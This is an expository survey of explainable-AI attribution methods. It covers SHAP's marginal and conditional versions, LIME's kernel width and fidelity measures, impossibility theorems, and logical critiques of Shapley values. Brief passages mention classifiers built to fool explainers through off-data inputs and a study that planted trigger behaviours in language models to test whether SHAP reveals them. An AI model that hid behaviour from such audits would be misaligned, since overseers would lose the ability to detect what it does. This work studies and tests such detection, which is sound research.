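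Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP using the conditional version. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version. So feature 2 should get 0.25 by their definition, but KernelSHAP gives it 0.

### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They say an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a certain value. In the copied-feature example, which they use to make their case, setting feature 2 has no effect on the output. The conditional version still gives feature 2 credit because *observing* it reveals the value of feature 1, through a relationship in the data rather than in the model.

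Janzing and colleagues argue that this doesn't require knowing which features cause which in the real world, because they separate an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the program's output no matter how the real characteristics affect one another. For example, an applicant's age may affect their employment history, but an analyst can still change one field on the form without changing the other.

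Sundararajan and Najmi observed the problem in a real dataset. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. A conditional attribution could therefore suggest that a lender's model uses a legally forbidden feature when it doesn't.

The main problem with the marginal version is that it runs the model on off-data inputs. In the copied-feature example, it asks for outputs when one feature is 1 and the other is 0, which never happens in real data. Suppose a model outputs 1 when both features are 1, 0 when both are 0, $a$ when only feature 1 is 1, and $b$ when only feature 2 is 1. For the input where both are 1, the marginal attributions are

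$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 + b - a}{4}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ never affect a decision about a real person, but they completely determine how the credit is split. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, feature 1's credit can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on $a$ and $b$. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25 whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

Training does not prepare a model to make sensible predictions on such inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, the third being the product of the other two. Replacing only the third almost always produces a record that breaks this rule. The model has learned very little about such records, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness with the racially biased classifiers they built.

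Aas and colleagues defend the conditional version. They argue that $v(S)$ should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$. That estimate is the conditional average if "best" means the smallest average squared error. For example, someone who knows that an applicant is 19 would rule out 30 years of employment. Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring such dependence between features can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

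The conditional version can also help find proxies. Suppose feature 1 is the applicant's postcode, feature 2 is race, and the model uses only the postcode. If everyone in one postcode is of one race and everyone in the other is of another, the model treats people exactly as if it used race. The marginal version gives race a value of 0, and the conditional version gives it 0.25. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, as the classic case. But taking the 0.25 to mean that the model uses race would be the mistake Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

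The conditional version is also hard to estimate. For 17 features, it needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the 131,072 subsets, so the analyst has to estimate them with a second statistical model, which may also be wrong. The analyst could instead average over the training records that match the applicant, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this fails if each of the applicant's values is unique in the data. Any one value then identifies the applicant's record, so every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does.

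The attributions also depend on which columns the analyst lists. In the copied-feature example, feature 1 gets 0.5 alone, 0.25 with one copy and about 0.17 with two copies, even though the model hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers. They describe a remedy by Frye, Feige and Rowat, which counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If feature 1 causes feature 2, feature 1 always joins first and gets the full 0.5. The remedy gives up symmetry, and its results depend on what the analyst knows or assumes about causes.

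Experiments haven't settled the dispute, because each group of researchers judged accuracy by a standard that matched the version it supported. Janzing and colleagues compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found that the marginal version came closer to the correct attributions. They defined a correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what the marginal version gives for any linear model. Aas and colleagues found that their own method was more accurate when features were dependent, but they measured accuracy against Shapley values that they had defined conditionally.

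Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22 and doubt that either is a good general measure of feature importance. The marginal version seems better for finding which inputs the model uses, because it never gives credit to an input that the model ignores, but it can still misstate how much the other inputs matter. A conditional attribution may give a clue about whether decisions vary with race, but comparing the decisions for different racial groups would be more direct.

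A number labelled "SHAP" could come from any of several versions of the method. KernelSHAP is marginal by default. TreeSHAP has a marginal version, which uses reference data, and a path-dependent version, which estimates the conditional averages from how many training records went down each branch. Those estimates can be poor, and Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP could be highly inaccurate by the conditional standard when features were dependent. In the copied-feature example, if a tree splits only on feature 1, the path-dependent version gives feature 2 zero because the tree contains no information about a feature it never uses.

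## How closely the simple model matches the complex one

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs in the chosen neighbourhood. The weighted squared error that LIME minimises is hard to judge by itself. An error of 0.1 is small if the black box's outputs range from 0 to 1, and large if they all lie between 0.6 and 0.7. The usual measure, R², therefore compares the error with how much the outputs vary:

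$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,[f(z_i) - g(z_i)]^2}{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,[f(z_i) - \bar f\,]^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs over the perturbations. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box on every perturbation. An R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting $\bar f$, and a negative value means it does worse.

The two-feature model used earlier outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.375. With equal weights, the squared distances from that average sum to 0.3875 and the squared errors of LIME's surrogate sum to 0.0625, so the surrogate's R² is 0.84. SHAP's surrogate has an R² of only 0.68 on the same four records, even though it matches the model exactly on the input being explained, where LIME's is off by 0.125. R² measures the match across the whole neighbourhood, so the surrogate with the higher R² may be less accurate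 for the person whose case is being explained.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found the same pattern in experiments. They compared LIME with surrogates that must reproduce the black box's output for the original input. LIME sometimes had the lower average error, and they found that this advantage came from not having to match the output for that input. LIME did consistently worse on what they call relevance error, which measures how much the black box's output varies among inputs that match the original on every feature the surrogate uses. If an explanation of a loan approval names only income and debt ratio, and the black box refuses 2% of the applicants who match on both, the relevance error is 0.02.

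They also proved that for a surrogate with $k$ features that is exact at the original input, the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error. In their notation, a larger $\sigma$ means a narrower neighbourhood. With five features, the factor is 32 if every combination of values counts equally, and about 1.9 if each extra changed feature makes a record seven times less likely. A small average fidelity error therefore limits the relevance error much more tightly when the neighbourhood is narrow.

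A surrogate can have high local fidelity even when the black box is wrong about the world. One that closely matched the newsgroup classifier would reproduce its reliance on message headers. A surrogate can also match the black box closely while using different features, as Rudin's example of a surrogate built on race showed.

### When a narrower neighbourhood explains less

The usual argument for local surrogates is that a complicated function looks simpler at close range. A model with a sudden jump shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model outputs 1 when $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and someone wants an explanation at $x = 1$. The method draws samples from a bell curve centred on 1 and fits a straight line, with every sample counting equally. The curve's standard deviation $s$ plays the part of the neighbourhood width. With a large number of samples,

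$$\text{slope} = \frac{\varphi(1/s)}{s}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\varphi(1/s)^2}{p\,(1-p)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $p$ is the share of samples above 0.

| Standard deviation | Samples below 0 | Slope | R² | Line's value at $x = 1$ | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
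| 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, only about one sample in 32,000 falls below 0, so a run with 5,000 samples would usually contain none. The fitted line would then be flat, and R² would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The explanation would be that $x$ has no effect, which is true close to $x = 1$ but useless to someone who wants to know why the output is 1 and not 0.

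The widest neighbourhood has the highest R² but is the least local. Its line predicts 0.60 at the input being explained, where the model outputs 1. Widening the neighbourhood further would raise R² towards 0.64 and shrink the slope towards zero.

The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses to measure local fidelity. By that measure the narrowest neighbourhood is the best of the three and the widest is the worst, the reverse of the order by R². Both measures are correct. The line fitted to the narrowest neighbourhood is almost never wrong, but its R² is low because there was almost no variation to explain.

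The common readings of both low and high R² values can therefore mislead. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats a value near 0 as a sign that the explanation is unreliable, but that test would reject a line that is typically off by only 0.006. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) takes a high value to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well, but the third row of the table has the highest R² and reflects local behaviour the least.

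Smooth models behave in the opposite way. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) ran LIME on a smooth curve with a single feature and found that R² fell as the kernel widened. This follows from Taylor's theorem, since a smooth curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. They recommend choosing a target for R² and then using the widest kernel that reaches it, because wider kernels give steadier results from run to run. For a boosted-tree model that used 79 features to predict the risk of death, they set the target at 0.9 and found a suitable width for each of two people. No width would reach 0.9 for the step model. A model made of many trees is probably somewhere in between, because it adds up many small steps that can look smooth at a moderate kernel width.

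### What the theory of tabular LIME predicts

A linear model is a good test for LIME because anyone can read the right answer from its coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg first analysed a simplified version in which LIME draws each feature independently from a bell curve, with the same spread for every feature. It weights samples by their actual distance from the input and fits the surrogate without a penalty. With enough samples, the coefficient of feature $j$ settles at a value that one can write as

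$$\beta_j = a_j \,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

where $a_j$ is the feature's true coefficient, $m_{\text{in}}$ is the feature's weighted average over samples in the same bin as the input, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is its weighted average over all the other samples. This is why LIME's coefficients track the true ones when the model is linear.

The difference in brackets can be zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the input's value is 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The weighted samples centre on 0.6 if the kernel is very narrow and on the overall mean of 0 if it is very wide. At a width of about 0.88 they centre on 0.34, the middle of the bin, so the averages inside and outside the bin are the same. LIME then gives the feature a coefficient of zero, however much the model depends on it.

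Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a model that computes $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and ignores eight other features. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 and the rest roughly zero. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The first kept its coefficient, so the kernel was still wide enough to pick up an effect. Even at a width of 1, the coefficients of two equally strong features differed in size by a factor of almost three. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the sizes.

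In a follow-up paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default implementation. Their results apply to any model with bounded outputs, as long as all features are continuous and the input lies within the range of the bins. The results again require many samples and no penalty or feature selection.

For linear models, the width then drops out of the formula, so no choice of width can cancel a coefficient, but the number of bins still can. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is the true one multiplied by the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose average is 0. The other four also average 0, so LIME's coefficient is zero. In their experiment with ten such features,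 changing from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

For non-linear models, the width again affects the coefficients and can even change their sign. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth non-linear model on wine data and found a feature whose coefficient was positive at some widths and negative at others. They recommend a large width and consider the default satisfactory. But as the width grows, each coefficient approaches the difference between the model's average output when the feature is in the input's bin and its average output when the feature is outside it. These averages are taken over the whole range of the samples, so the explanation is no longer local.

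Binning also creates artefacts for models built from trees. LIME's distance only counts mismatched bins, so a sample far from the input still counts as fairly close if they share a bin on one of two features. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a two-feature tree on data with a single bump, then used LIME to explain inputs that were far from the bump but aligned with it on the first feature. The tree's output was flat around those inputs, but LIME gave the first feature a large coefficient. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because alignments are then rarer, so the problem may be smaller for the 17-feature credit model.

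### Drawing the samples at the right distance

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) studied the conflict between locality and fidelity by using LIME, with the binning turned off, to explain a random forest trained on a standard wine dataset. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. The paper plots R² at different widths for two wines, and at those widths the surrogate never explained more than 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs.

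The zeros came about because LIME draws its samples without regard to the kernel width and weights them afterwards. With a narrow kernel, almost all of the weight falls on the original input, so the fit has effectively one data point. Visani and colleagues identified another cause: when all the weights are tiny, the penalty in LIME's default fit outweighs the errors and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. They argue for dropping the penalty, because it is meant for noisy data and the black box's outputs contain no noise.

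Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME (for "smoothed"), draws the samples at about the right distance in the first place and gives them all equal weight. This requires inputs between "present" and "absent", so s-LIME fades an image patch partly to black where LIME would replace it entirely. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with each feature at that exact point. (An unrelated method with the same name deals with sampling noise.)

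The improvement over LIME was often large for smooth models. The average R² rose from 0.42 with LIME to 1.00 with s-LIME on a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, and from 0.58 to 0.80 on a neural network for handwritten digits. For a random forest on the COMPAS data, R² stayed at 0.30. A forest's output is flat between its steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and s-LIME with a narrow neighbourhood correctly returns zeros. Gaudel and colleagues call this explanation mathematically consistent but useless, and suggest a wider neighbourhood or a surrogate made of rules. The method also can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent, with no values in between.

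Another approach is to make the surrogate more flexible. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the linear model with a decision tree whose splits are gradual, and reports higher R² on several tabular datasets. The drawback is that the reader has to follow a path through a tree instead of reading a short list of numbers.

### Scores on records that don't exist

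A surrogate's R² normally measures how well it matches the complex model on the same kind of altered records used to fit it. When LIME explains a prediction from tabular data, many of those records are unlike the real data, so a surrogate with a high R² can still match the model very poorly on records of real people.

Suppose two features are always equal in real data, so only the first two rows of this table occur. A fit that weights all four rows equally gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.55 and the second a coefficient of −0.45.

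| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Occurs in real data | Model | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1.00 | 1.075 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0.00 | 0.075 |

R² is 0.96 over all four rows but −1.25 over the two real ones, so a constant prediction of 0.65 would fit the real rows better. The surrogate is off by 0.075 in every row, which is small compared with the gap between 0 and 1 in the impossible rows but large compared with the gap of 0.10 between the real ones. The two large coefficients come mostly from the impossible rows, and the real data provide no evidence for them.

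The obvious check is to score the surrogate on real records close to the input, such as those of past applicants who resemble the refused one, but there may be few such records. With 1,000 records and 17 features, even the nearest ones might not be very close to the input.

Recent work on improving fidelity still tends to measure it on synthetic samples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* computes its error on 50,000 of them, with distance weights like LIME's. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use real nearest neighbours only to check whether similar people get similar explanations, and they compute R² on perturbations. Like most improvements in this literature, theirs is therefore a closer match to the black box on synthetic samples.

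### Whether the explanation names the right features

Researchers can test this directly when they know which features a model uses. Gaudel and colleagues did so with models simple enough to read. Recall is the share of the features the model uses that appear in the explanation. LIME's averages, at the width with the best R², were as follows.

| Data | Model | R² | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
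| Diabetes | logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | decision tree | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | decision tree | 0.36 | 0.65 |

On the diabetes data, LIME found slightly more of the right features for the tree than for the logistic regression, even though its R² for the tree was less than half as high. A surrogate can get the shape of the model wrong and still identify the right inputs. For example, a straight line fitted to the step model correctly shows that $x$ matters.

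Gaudel and colleagues nevertheless found R² useful for choosing a width. In their tests on time series, the width with the highest R² also gave the explanations that overlapped most with the parts of the series the model used. This gives some support for comparing R² between two widths on the same model, if the aim is only to find the important features, but much less for applying one pass mark to every model. With s-LIME, recall for the COMPAS logistic regression rose from 0.52 to 1.00, which suggests that LIME's poor result there came from its sampling rather than from the limits of linear surrogates.

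When nobody knows which features the model uses, researchers commonly run a deletion test instead, removing the top-ranked features and measuring how much the prediction changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) ran this test on six models that predict how goods will travel. Removing SHAP's top five features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features. The removals flipped 22.5% of the predictions for SHAP, 17.8% for LIME and 5.2% for the random features.

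This is good evidence that both methods find features that matter to the models. But a random choice is easy to beat, and the test treats the five features as a group, so it can't show whether the methods rank or score them correctly. Removing a value from a table also means replacing it with something else, which can again create inputs unlike the real data.

Deletion scores can also be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) calls its deletion score "fidelity", although the score doesn't compare a surrogate with a black box. For a model built with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, the score was about 0.62 whether the test removed the three highest-ranked features or the top 82. A score that changes so little can't show whether the ranking was good. "Fidelity" figures from two papers are comparable only if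 they measure the same thing.

A stricter test is to plant a rule in a model and see whether the explanation reveals it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) did this with language models, using global SHAP rankings, which summarise behaviour over many inputs. In about 42% of cases for the GPT models and 33% for the Llama models, the top-ranked feature was one that triggered the planted behaviour. These results don't show how often SHAP would find the rule behind a single decision.

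## What an attribution allows a reader to conclude

The refused applicant's loan term had the largest attribution, and it counted towards refusal. Even if the software computes every attribution exactly, the attributions don't show that a shorter loan would lower the predicted risk, or that a feature with an attribution of zero is irrelevant and not worth changing. Many readers would draw both conclusions.

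*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a team that studied the entry rules for cancer trials and concluded that a rule with a Shapley value close to zero had no effect on the survival results.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Suppose an applicant wants a 24-month loan, and the reference data contain equal numbers of 12-month and 48-month loans. The table gives the risk that four different models predict for five loan terms. Between those terms, each model's predictions change linearly. For now, the loan term is the models' only feature.

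| Model | 12 months | 20 | 24 | 28 | 48 | Attribution at 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction, 0.50, minus the average prediction on the reference data. That average is 0.40 for models A, B and C, so their attributions are all +0.10, although a slightly longer loan raises the risk in A, lowers it in B and makes no difference in C. The average for model D is 0.50, so its attribution is zero, although D behaves exactly like A between 20 and 28 months.

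Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models like these exist for any attribution and any local behaviour a reader might want to test. Their theorem has four premises, and the example shows the role of each.

Completeness ties the attribution to the average prediction on the reference data. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Adding any function of 16 other features to model A would therefore leave the loan term's attribution at +0.10. Marginal SHAP satisfies both premises. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's rate of change along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Conditional SHAP breaks linearity when features are dependent, as in the copied-feature example, where it gave 0.25 to a feature the model ignored.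 The theorem then doesn't apply to it, but breaking linearity doesn't help a reader who wants to know what a change would do.

The third premise is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in whatever way the reader is testing for near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. A random forest can't, strictly speaking, because its output changes in steps, but it could still match every number in the table.

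Finally, the reference data must include points outside the neighbourhood that the reader cares about. Here the neighbourhood runs from 20 to 28 months, and all the reference loans lie outside it. Changing a model's predictions at 12 and 48 months therefore changes the attribution without changing the predictions near the applicant. With ordinary training data, a single record outside the neighbourhood can be enough.

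The conclusion concerns any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the output rises or falls. Let specificity be the rule's chance of correctly answering "rises", taken for the rising model on which it does worst. Let sensitivity be the same for "falls". Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, and always answering "rises" scores 0 and 1. No rule is guaranteed to beat guessing, because a rule receives +0.10 for both models A and B and so must treat them alike. If it answers "rises" 80% of the time, it will be right about A 80% of the time and about B 20% of the time. The same argument applies to whether the output changes at all, using models A and C.

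### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case. It applies whenever the possible models include a pair like A and B, even if training would almost never produce B. It therefore doesn't imply that attributions are useless for the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that, for certain reference data, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. This may be hardly better than always giving the same answer. Suppose $n$ is 2, the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The attribution is then $0.4a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 2.5, while the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.5. The sign is wrong when $a$ is between these two values, which happens 30.2%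 of the time. Always answering "falls" would be wrong 30.9% of the time.

The theorem does not apply to linear models. A feature's SHAP attribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a reader who knows the distance can work out the coefficient. The sign alone can still mislead. Suppose each extra month of loan length adds 0.01 to the predicted risk and the average loan is 20 months. An applicant who wants a 12-month loan gets an attribution of −0.08 for loan length, even though a longer loan would raise their predicted risk.

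The gradient escapes as well, if the change is small enough, but it gives no warning of a jump a little further away.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. If LIME sampled only between 20 and 28 months and fitted a straight line, the slope would be +0.01 for model A and −0.01 for model B. LIME's default version for tabular data, which compares averages inside and outside a bin, could miss this difference. If the bin ran from 20 to 28 months, evenly spread samples would average 0.50 inside it for both models, and the coefficient wouldn't show which model's output was rising.

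### Experiments with trained models

To find out whether trained models cause the same trouble, Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, about the origin of wines, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset and picked 20 test records. For each record, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether changing the feature made an unusually large difference.

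SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. LIME's good results don't carry over to its default settings for tables, because the tested version drew its samples from a narrow bell curve around each record.

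SHAP's poor results on direction may be partly due to how Bilodeau and colleagues read the attributions. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above a threshold, which was the same for every record. With a threshold of zero, this rule would be right only half the time on a linear model whose features are spread evenly around their averages, because the attribution changes sign when a feature crosses its average. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation, since it generally did worse when the baseline was each feature's average than when it was the minimum, which no record can be below. A reader who also checked which side of the average each value was on might have done better with SHAP. But the researchers chose their rule to match how others in the field use attributions, so the results are fair evidence against that practice.

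### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model until the answer is clear. If the applicant wants to know whether a shorter loan would lower the predicted risk, the lender can change the term and run the model again. Only 47 whole-month terms are shorter than 48 months, so 47 queries would answer the question.

For a feature that varies continuously, they worked out how many queries are enough to discover whether the output depends on it near the input. The method tries $n$ random values and reports a dependence if the output moves. It never raises a false alarm, and its chance of catching a real dependence is at least

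$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the output that counts, $\delta$ is how far the feature can move, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the dependence, so five queries have a 92% chance of detecting it.

The number of queries needed grows very quickly if several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to catch a dependence more than 90% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if the chance per query fell from 0.4 to 0.4^10, or about one in 9,500. The guarantee also requires a limit on how fast the model's output can change, and a random forest has no such limit because its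 output jumps.

A direct query also tests only the change that someone makes to the inputs. Running the credit model with a 24-month term shows what happens if everything else stays the same. In practice, a shorter loan for the same amount means higher monthly payments, so if the model also uses those, the lender has to change both inputs.

### Credit for features that make no difference

Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features in their proof, although they expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values. An entry rule for a clinical trial has only two values, because it either applies or doesn't. Both inferences can still fail for two-valued features, as in this model from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024).

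| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input being explained is the first row, and all four rows are equally common in the reference data. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only feature 1 is fixed at its value in the input, and to 1.25 if only feature 2 is. Feature 1 therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is zero. Feature 2 raises the average by 0.5 if it is fixed first and has no effect if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. But changing only feature 2 in this input leaves the output at 1, while changing only feature 1 raises it to 1.5.

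Marques-Silva and Huang have built a broader criticism of SHAP on examples like this. It relies on a logical definition of relevance, given in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the table, feature 1 is sufficient by itself, so it is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

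The main example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The input being explained is all zeros, so the output is 0. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 at zero guarantees that output, and no smaller set of features does, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

Feature 1, the only irrelevant feature, nevertheless has the largest Shapley value. The average output over all 16 possible inputs is 3/16. Feature 1 raises this average by 3/16 when it joins the coalition first, by 1/4 when it joins second or third, and by nothing when it joins last. These contributions average 0.172 over the four positions. Each of the other three features gets −0.120.

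Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features on all 16 inputs. The middle column counts a function if the problem occurs for at least one input. The last column is their counts divided by the total number of inputs.

| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
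| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The paper emphasises the share of functions, but the share of inputs is more useful to someone with a single explanation. By that measure, a wrong ranking occurs in one case in ten, and the kind of failure in the decision tree is rare. Neither column shows how often trained models have these problems, because the count gives every possible function the same weight. Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already described the first three problems, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that wrong rankings can occur with any number of features.

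### Repairs, and the case for leaving SHAP alone

In their later work, the critics blame the value function $v(S)$ and keep Shapley's averaging rule. Létoffé and colleagues propose setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the decision tree, features 2, 3 and 4 get a third each and feature 1 gets nothing. Under this definition, a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

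However, the new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show which way a feature pushed the prediction or by how many percentage points. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them exactly is intractable in general even for a class of logic circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores are quick to calculate.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, get around this by checking sufficiency only against a sample of records. A set of features counts as sufficient if no record in the sample contradicts it, so the scores may be wrong if the sample misses a counterexample. They compared this method, nuSHAP, with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both. The two methods' rankings of the top five features had essentially nothing in common. This shows only that the two definitions disagree. They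 call it conclusive evidence of SHAP's flaws, but the disagreement counts against SHAP only if one already prefers the new definition.

A repair that needs less computation, sSHAP, replaces the model's output with 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 if it changes, then runs ordinary SHAP. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP never did. But sSHAP wouldn't fix the four-feature tree above, because that tree's outputs are already 0 and 1, so the replacement only reverses the signs of the SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues accept that sSHAP offers no guarantee for models with two classes.

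SHAP's answer for that tree can also be defended. The tree can output 1 only if feature 1 is 0, so learning that it is 0 makes an output of 1 more likely. Aas and colleagues think $v(S)$ should capture this kind of information. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that feature 1 plays no part in producing the output of 0 or in changing it. But feature 1 does affect whether changing feature 2 works. Changing only feature 2 to 1 turns the output into 1, while changing both features leaves it at 0. Someone who believed feature 1 was irrelevant could therefore change it too and cancel the effect of changing feature 2.

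Sufficiency is about which facts guarantee this decision, while SHAP is about what moved the prediction away from the average. If a feature's exact marginal Shapley value is non-zero, a reader can safely conclude only that the model uses that feature for at least some inputs.

### From the model to the world

Many researchers treat an attribution as a fact about customers, patients or markets, not just about the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them from leading journals. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Some took SHAP values to reveal which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests, and one recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

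Wang and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. They checked whether the explanations gave the right direction for each feature's effect and ranked the features correctly by importance. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were far off, even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that caused errors. Errors also arose because several models can predict equally well while relying on different features. A researcher who explains only one model would never notice this, so Wang and colleagues suggest training several and checking whether their explanations agree. This agreement was a much better sign that the explanations were accurate than agreement between the models' predictions. Wang and colleagues would still use the explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which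 researchers should then test by other means.

An attribution can describe a perfect model correctly and still mislead a reader about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second records only the noise. A perfect model recovers the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, the readings are 5 and 2. When both sensors average zero, SHAP gives the first +5 and the second −2. The −2 describes the model correctly, because the model does use the second sensor. But the second reading has no statistical association with the signal, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that high values go with a weak signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables.

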